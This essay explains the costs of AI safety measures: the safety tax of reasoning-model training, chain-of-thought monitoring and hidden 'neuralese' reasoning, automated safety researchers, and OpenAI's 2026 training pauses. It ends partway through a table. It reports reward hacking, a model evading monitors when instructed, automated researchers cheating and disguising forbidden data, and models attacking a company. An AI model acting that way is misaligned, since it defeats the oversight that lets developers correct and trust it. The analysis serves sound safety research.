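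A developer can still use RLHF to make a model helpful without also training it to be harmless. Bai and colleagues found that it was far easier to provoke harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful. A technique reliably spreads safety only if companies can't get the useful part separately, and with RLHF they can. A reply to Berg's post makes a similar point about AI systems that think through an action before taking it. The same mechanism can check whether the action will work and whether it is ethical, so the ethical check takes almost no extra work to develop, but running it makes each decision slightly slower.

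A safety technique that makes AI more profitable will probably also attract more competitors. This is a drawback for a developer that depends on its lead, because closer competitors leave less time for safety techniques that slow it down. The commenter who disputed Christiano's claim guessed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

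### Whether the tax returned with reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which greatly improves their mathematics and science. This can undo earlier safety training, so developers have to repair the model's safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability the repair takes away.

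The team started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had made from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen series. They trained two versions of it, each with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One version used DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other used examples from SafeChain, which contain long reasoning about the question. The team then measured both versions' accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). They also asked each version 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to count the harmful answers.

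| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points and left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original Qwen model. Training on either dataset took no more than 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the burden was lost capability, which would last as long as a developer used the model.

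The team repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects varied more. It lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. That is a poor result for SafeChain, but it doesn't fit a simple trade of reasoning for safety. SafeChain's creators had reported that training on it improved reasoning on some tests.

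Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training, which they called a simplified version of what companies do. The simplification matters because a model trained only on harmful questions and curt refusals for its last five rounds may well become less likely to reason at length. OpenAI found in 2022 that mixing in earlier training material reduces this kind of damage. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which inspired the experiment, describes a final stage meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning.

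### Work in 2026 on reducing the loss

Later researchers have mostly treated the loss as a fault in the training data or method. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to DeepSeek's model because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a similar explanation by rewriting existing safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would write. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and by 21.2% with another dataset, R1-ACT, and the models remained about as safe. These gains do not show that the models regained all their original ability. The loss also grew with the mismatch between the examples and the model's own style, which makes the explanation more convincing.

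If this is correct, preparation can considerably reduce the performance lost to safety training. A developer that already has the tools to rewrite its safety data can produce a suitable version for each new model, while one that adds a batch of refusals from another source just before release risks a much larger loss.

Other methods change how the model learns from the data. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It aims to make the model safer without weakening its reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trains a model to be safe in its written reasoning as well as its answers. Adding one component to the rest of the method made models safer and raised their scores on all four reasoning tests. However, training the written reasoning may make it less useful for monitoring the model.

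Safety training may still reduce a model's reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded from earlier work that the available remedies reduced the loss but left "a slight drawback". But a model can clearly be both safe and strong at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and one from Qwen's. The comparison didn't measure how much better those models would have reasoned without safety training.

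The same information is missing for frontier systems. Measuring the tax requires the model as it was before safety training, which companies rarely let outsiders use. Bai and colleagues had that access at Anthropic and found gains in their largest models, but those models predate reasoning training and were far less capable than current ones. Frontier developers can also mix safety examples with other training and generate them with their own models, so their models probably lose much less than the 31 points that a 32-billion-parameter model lost with DirectRefusal. Still, losing even 2 or 3 points could matter to a company whose nearest rival is just behind it, and the published experiments are too different from frontier practice to rule out a loss of that size.

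## Readable reasoning, a safeguard that may become more expensive

Reasoning models, such as the ones Huang and colleagues tested, write out their work in a text called the chain of thought before they answer. A developer can supervise a model by having a monitor, usually a second AI model, read this text and flag signs that the model is about to cheat on a task, deceive a user or break into a computer system. Frontier developers already do this, so the technique takes little further work to set up. But as models become more capable, the text may show less of how they reach their answers, and a developer may have to give up more to prevent that.

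### Why the text is cheap to read

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed series of layers. A transformer with 100 layers can perform at most 100 steps in a row before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps, the model writes an intermediate result, feeds it back in at the first layer and continues.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They concluded that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the model's written text at some point. They added that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write plain statements such as "Let's hack". A model may also write out its reasoning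 on easier problems, where it doesn't need to, but a developer can rely on this much less.

Developers introduced the chain of thought because it made models better at hard problems. As with RLHF, the safety benefit came with a product that customers wanted. The added running cost is mainly the monitor's computing, which is worth paying for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and that they improved faster as they used more computing.

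Reading everything can still be expensive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all customer use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

A developer also makes sacrifices to keep the text worth reading. It can avoid rewarding or punishing the text during training, use a smaller model that reasons for longer, or reject designs in which the model reasons outside text.

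### Leaving the text alone during training

If the grader that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning also sees the model's reasoning and penalizes suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behavior. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend that automated graders not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

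Withholding the model's reasoning from the grader takes almost no engineering. The main drawback is that the developer can't reward shorter reasoning, which would make every answer cheaper, or train the model to keep its reasoning polite, which matters if customers can see it. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users, partly because embarrassing passages would create pressure to clean it up.

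The developer may also give up some safety because it can't use methods such as *Beyond Safe Answers*. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that training the reasoning directly could make models substantially better aligned. They accepted that a developer might reasonably trade a little readability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can also change its written reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI checked two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss, and even some improvement early on. Two runs are not much evidence, and OpenAI did not rule out a loss in much larger ones.

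Researchers may be able to repair text that has become less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. The reward is high when the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The team tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed it. Monitoring improved in all three.

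If the method works on frontier models, a developer could do the extra work of making reasoning readable once, during training. The method rewards the text directly but doesn't use a monitor, so the model gains nothing by fooling one. But text can still predict an answer very well without revealing why the model chose it.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI's 2025 study used the term "monitorability tax" for the cost of choosing a model that is easier to monitor. The researchers expected a large model to do more of its reasoning internally because it does more computation per token. A smaller model might reach the same answer by writing out more of its reasoning.

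To test this, they trained a series of models, using up to a hundred times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then gave each model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured its capability as the average pass rate on three standard tests. Finally, they compared how easy the models were to monitor when their capability was equal.

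The researchers used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. In some evaluations, they added a hint to a question, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to detect cheating on a coding task. The score was G-mean², which by its standard definition is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

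In general, a developer that planned to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort, which would give similar capability and better monitorability but use more computing. OpenAI also described the tax as a small loss of capability compared with using the extra computing on the large model. The invented figures below show how the two descriptions are compatible.

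| Invented case | Tokens written | Computing per token | Total computing | Tasks solved | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 | 63% | 0.55 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 60% | 0.75 |

A developer that needs to solve 60% of tasks must use 50% more computing with the small model. One that has already decided to use 6,000 units of computing gives up 3 percentage points of capability. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state a typical size for the tax or cover waiting time, which could matter a great deal to customers if the small model must write six times as much.

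OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier, so chance may have affected the comparison. The capability tests were also close to the training tasks. A more basic problem for a frontier developer is that a small model can replace a large one that is reasoning briefly, but probably can't match a large one reasoning at full effort. The method therefore suits work well within reach of existing models, and helps little with the new capabilities that a developer is deciding whether to release.

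Asking the model follow-up questions costs less. After a model had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked it questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This generally improved monitoring, most of all when the model had reasoned only briefly at first, though OpenAI called these results preliminary. As with the second stage of Anthropic's classifiers, the developer pays only for the cases it chooses to examine.

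### Declining designs that reason outside text

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its middle two layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network performs eight steps between tokens instead of four. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which researchers can't yet read reliably.

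*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If a rival achieved those savings, a developer that declined the design would need two to ten times the rival's computing for the same performance. By Leike's measure, that would be an alignment tax of 100% to 900%, far above the 10% that already worried him. Competitors would also find it harder to copy hidden reasoning by training their own models on it, which gives developers another reason to adopt the design.

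The savings at the frontier may be much smaller. Looping a layer doesn't add room for more knowledge, as a new layer would. Each additional loop also uses computing power that the model could have used to write more. Astral Codex Ten adds that developers can't yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, because models learn to reason largely from human writing. For now, developers have a commercial reason to keep most long reasoning in text. If someone finds a way to train models to reason without human writing, declining to use looping could very quickly become more expensive.

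OpenAI has already used loops in part of Astra, as the technology news site The Information first reported on 1 September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as responding that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable, and that the number of steps between tokens was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

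Pachocki's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Developers have added ordinary layers for years, and a network with 200 real layers can reason unseen for as many steps as one that runs 100 layers twice. A developer that cares about monitoring should therefore limit the number of steps between tokens, whether they come from loops or from new layers. Even doubling that number is not obviously harmless, and repeated increases of that size would soon make it large.

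Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The 2025 position paper recommended that developers weigh the effect on monitoring before adopting a new design, and document the decision if they released the model, but it set no red line. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

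### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra's reasoning did turn out to be harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's safety overview. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in its model card and said it held across most output lengths. When instructed to avoid monitors in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

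OpenAI released the model anyway. It regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional one, and it reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied on the written reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because that reasoning revealed less. Losing readable reasoning therefore makes it harder for a developer to check whether its other safety work has succeeded.

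The loops may not be the main cause. In September, Pachocki said he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. In November, he and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased how much models could do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. The team called these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

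If that is right, even a developer that never uses a loop will have to sacrifice more to keep reasoning readable. Developers ordinarily improve models through better pretraining and more reinforcement learning, so one that avoided these methods to preserve readability would give up much of its progress. The relationship is less consistent in small models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, stronger performance went with lower monitorability in mathematics but higher in coding.

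A safeguard that is ready for one model can thus require too many sacrifices to use on the next. Korbak and colleagues suggested that if monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier saved version of the model, losing whatever the model had learned since. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November, the company was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment. Such measurements at least let a developer see a decline in monitorability while it can still choose an earlier version.

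### When a rival gives up readable text

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and taking it further. By this argument, a developer that keeps its models readable will lose customers to a cheaper rival, and the leading models will become unreadable anyway.

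The argument is persuasive for looped designs if the savings are anywhere near 50%. It is much weaker for hiding the text from graders, because a developer that does this gives its rivals little advantage to exploit. A developer that keeps readable text also gets some of the benefit whatever its rivals do. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank. Developers also use the text to find faulty tests and training tasks, so a rival that gave it up would lose something too. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable can make those models safer for as long as it can afford to, but it probably can't keep the whole industry's models readable.

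A shared norm against looping would cost each developer less than declining it alone. Suppose looping halves the computing needed for a given level of performance. A developer that declines it alone pays twice as much for computing as its rival and may lose its customers and its lead. If both decline, both still pay the higher computing bill, but neither gains on the other. Customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices.

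OpenAI has made a similar case. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. The criteria at the first level would focus on monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued common standards would spare more cautious companies a competitive disadvantage, and pointed out that it had paused training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

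The norm would need a measure that companies can check in one another's models. OpenAI proposed setting the capability levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open how the norm would be enforced. Monitorability may be easier to compare. In April 2026 OpenAI released data and code from its evaluations so that other developers could report results on the same tests, although some depend on private data.

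Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The body could write the technical specifications that Kokotajlo asked for. But a voluntary standard would bind only the companies that joined, and a developer outside it would gain more from looping once its largest competitors had agreed not to use it.

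## Automated safety researchers and the value of work done early

People developed the safety techniques in the earlier cases, often over several years. AI systems may soon take over much of this work. If a developer can run thousands of automated researchers shortly before it decides whether to use a dangerous model, those researchers might redo in weeks work that now takes people years. Research done today would then do little to lower the alignment tax for the decision that matters most.

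Two experiments from the summer of 2026 give some idea of what automated researchers can do. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were very different.

### Research with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

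For each failure, four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five copies of Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model on one processor for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results and reuse the code. They knew which benchmarks would be used to score their methods but never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

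The team scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model's benchmark score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the method had closed half the gap. They combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40% rather than 57%.

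Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors, which compares with $1,200 for one human researcher working a single eight-hour day.

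### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the ten failures. These participants had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented and scored all 30 submissions. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

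The team declined to call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for lost capability and scored above zero. A researcher who could have tested an idea even once might well have noticed the problem and fixed it.

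On deception, the agents' advantage depends heavily on whether they are compared with the average researcher or the best one. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reported that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person must have closed well over half the gap without any feedback.

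The methods also lowered scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check rejected a method only if it clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* presented the chosen methods as preserving general capability, and the later version changed this to "largely" preserving it. A loss of 10 points could be too much for a developer with a close rival, even if the research cost under $1,000.

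A smaller trial was closer to the problem a developer actually faces. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of its more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Leike had reported three months for OpenAI's whole sequence of alignment training, so 60 hours would be a large reduction. However, Sonnet optimised its data for the same kind of automated audit that the team used to compare the two models, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with much more than these ten failures.

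### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. An agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the results.

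The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the team scored the two manuscripts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

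Another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, but used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The similar failure makes it less likely that the software around Opus caused the problem.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They plan to test newer models, so the result may soon be outdated. Still, the papers were poor by the authors' account, and bias alone probably doesn't explain the scores.

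The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that Chen's agents had a number to improve, so they could try an idea, see whether the number rose and continue from there. The agents in the other experiment had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to start again. Safety research involves both kinds of work, so with automation, some of it may take very little human effort long before the rest does.

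### How automation moves the peak in the alignment tax

Owen Cotton-Barratt's tax functions help to explain how this unevenness could affect how much work safety requires. They plot the level of safety a technology needs against its capability. Both can be measured by the total work needed to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months. The alignment tax is the safety work divided by the capability work. If a technology took 1,000 researcher-months to develop and needs another 100 to make it safe, the tax is 10%.

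The required safety work levels off once people solve a problem like fire safety, but keeps rising for a problem like computer security. Cotton-Barratt expected the safety tax to start low for most technologies, since a weak technology does little harm. It would then peak while researchers were still learning how to make the technology safe, and later settle at the level needed to apply what they had learned.

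The height of the peak determines how much developers must give up at the worst point. A sudden peak is harder to manage than a gradual one. Suppose a breakthrough raises the required safety work from 100 researcher-months to 200 almost overnight. The total tax is still only about 20%, but nearly all new work has to go into safety until developers have done the extra 100 researcher-months. Duration matters too, because developers may accept a high tax for a few months but refuse it for years.

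AI differs from most technologies because it can do research on itself. A better AI system may speed up work on its successor's capabilities, safety or both, whereas better solar panels don't help anyone research solar panel safety. In an invented example, the next model requires 100 units of capability work and 20 units of safety work at today's pace.

| Research that AI makes ten times faster | Capability work | Safety work | Alignment tax |
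|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Capability only | 10 | 20 | 200% |
| Safety only | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Both | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Faster capability research raises the tax even though the safety problem is no harder. Cotton-Barratt thought this was most likely when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and he expected the tax to peak then. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning it. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others.

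Capability research may be easier to automate early because it has better measures of success. The two experiments fit this explanation, although Chen's agents showed that some safety problems have usable measures too. Cotton-Barratt was not very confident about where the tax would peak. He also suggested that AI might help developers and governments coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to bear if that help came before the peak.

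### What six months of earlier research saves

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer needs ten months at today's pace to get a safety technique ready for a new model. If researchers do six months of that work beforehand, four months remain, which fits within the developer's five-month lead. The lead would be shorter if AI also helped its rival catch up faster.

| Effect of AI | Lead | Time needed without earlier research | Time needed with earlier research |
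|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 5 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Safety work five times faster | 5 months | 2 months | 0.8 months |
| Safety work and the rival's progress five times faster | 1 month | 2 months | 0.8 months |
| Only the rival's progress five times faster | 1 month | 10 months | 4 months |

If AI doesn't speed up safety work, the earlier research saves six months, and the technique is ready in time only because of it. If AI makes safety work five times faster and nothing else changes, the same research saves only 1.2 months, and the technique would have been ready in time without it. People who doubt the value of early work usually have something like this second case in mind.

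But the rival will probably have automated researchers too. If it closes the gap five times as fast, the five-month lead shrinks to one month, and saving 1.2 months again decides whether the technique is ready. So the value of early research depends on how much AI speeds up safety work compared with how much it speeds up the rival. In the last case, the developer is too late either way and would have needed at least nine months of useful work beforehand.

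The example assumes that every month of early research replaces a month of later work. The dispute over early research is largely about whether this is true.

### Reasons to wait

The models that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Experiments on today's models can only approximate the behaviour of a system that could cause a catastrophe, whereas researchers at the decisive moment will be able to study the real system. A misleading early result can do harm if it gives those later researchers false confidence.

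Labour will also be cheaper later, especially for engineering. A participant in the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay on what to research if powerful AI arrives soon, recommended postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering becomes cheap compared with other work. Kirgis and colleagues' results support this advice, because engineering was the part of the work their agents could already do. A team may spend a year building software that agents could build in a week shortly afterwards.

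Early methods may also fail on later models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment earlier in 2026 in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance.

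Wen and colleagues tried only a simple version of the method and suspected that they had applied it badly. They also thought that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data. This is a problem both for people who want to prepare methods in advance and for anyone relying on automation at the last minute. If findings from small models don't carry over, the agents will have to experiment on the large model, which takes longer and costs more.

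Finally, early research takes people away from other work. One critic of the essay on long-horizon research guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, and preferred to work on existing systems or policy. Even someone who accepts all the essay's reasoning has to compare early technical research with those alternatives.

### What automation cannot easily hurry

Some experiments have to run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. Chen's agents could each complete about 30 rounds in 48 hours because training and testing were quick. Chen and colleagues warned that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days, or all of a three-month lead. More agents could run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for one round's results before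 starting an experiment that depended on them.

This affects which work is worth doing early. Suppose that two of the ten months in the invented example are slow experiments and installation that AI can't speed up, and that AI does the other eight months of work five times faster. With no preparation, the developer needs 3.6 months. If its six months of early research cover only work that AI could have sped up, it still needs 2.4 months, a saving of 1.2. If they include the two slow months, it needs 0.8 months, a saving of 2.8.

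Integrating a safety technique probably involves a lot of slow work, because a developer has to try it in its own systems and find out what breaks. Anthropic took about a year to make its jailbreak classifiers cheap to run, and had a version in use for much of that time. Automated researchers might have found the cheaper design sooner, but they could not have given the company months of experience running classifiers in a few weeks.

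People will also have to check what the automated researchers produce. The researchers who reviewed the papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions and could see where the agents' conclusions went beyond the evidence. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and a developer without experienced people might have believed that recommendation.

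*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways to estimate the value of early safety research. In the additive model, human research is a small contribution next to what AI will do, so early work has little value beyond its direct results. In the multiplicative model, a person's experience makes a whole team of AI researchers more productive, and experience gained now could be worth ten times as much later. The multiplicative model seems more realistic for problems where people must judge the results, though the additive model may be closer to the truth for problems with a good automatic score.

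Cheating by automated researchers makes their work harder to check. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these reran an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data. None became a method that the team reported. The team's monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss cheating by models whose reasoning is less readable. The team also noted that its agents had not tried very hard to avoid detection. A developer would need monitors that work on more deceptive agents before it could safely depend on those agents' research.

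### Early work that automated researchers use

Chen's agents depended heavily on earlier human research. For every benchmark the agents tried to improve, people had decided what to measure and had written or checked the questions. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. Wen and colleagues concluded from their own experiment that the main bottleneck is shifting from inventing and running methods to designing evaluations.

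The agents also borrowed most of their methods. Almost all (98%) of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This compares single runs, so it is only suggestive.

However, 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All 60 runs began with the same published literature, so the result does not show that human research contributed nothing. It does suggest that a brief new idea from an experienced researcher adds little once agents have read that literature. In the earlier experiment, giving each agent a different direction helped considerably, perhaps because those agents were weaker or the problem was different.

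Developers can also automate routine safety work before AI is able to choose research directions. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research, including the ideas. Its author thought many human-designed processes were ready to automate and that automating them would improve safety immediately, but was much more sceptical about automating research. Automated researchers could later use the software built for these processes, so its value does not depend entirely on predicting when those researchers will arrive.

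Unfinished theoretical research is harder to assess. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a research programme with no prospect of practical use for decades can help, because people can direct later AI systems to complete it. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Critics replied that a mistaken programme could entrench bad ideas, and that a misaligned AI could not be trusted to finish a good one.

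They also disagreed about who would direct the research. One participant thought researchers would have to convince the leaders of AI companies, which control most of the computing power. Another expected at least one company to keep selling access to models nearly as good as its best, so outsiders could pursue their own programmes. That becomes less likely if companies withhold their most dangerous models. In that case, a developer that hands safety research over to AI during a short lead would choose the problems itself, and would have little time to define a problem that nobody yet knew how to measure.

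## OpenAI's training pauses and withheld model in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI had to do a lot of safety work quickly, and gave some of it to teams of AI agents. It twice paused training of its most advanced models, held back its largest planned training run, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been preparing to release. The company has published most of the dates and a few figures on computing power, but very little about lost sales.

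### The four decisions

| Decision | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | After the July incident | By 18 August | 2 weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August | At least 10 days |
| Pause in reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |
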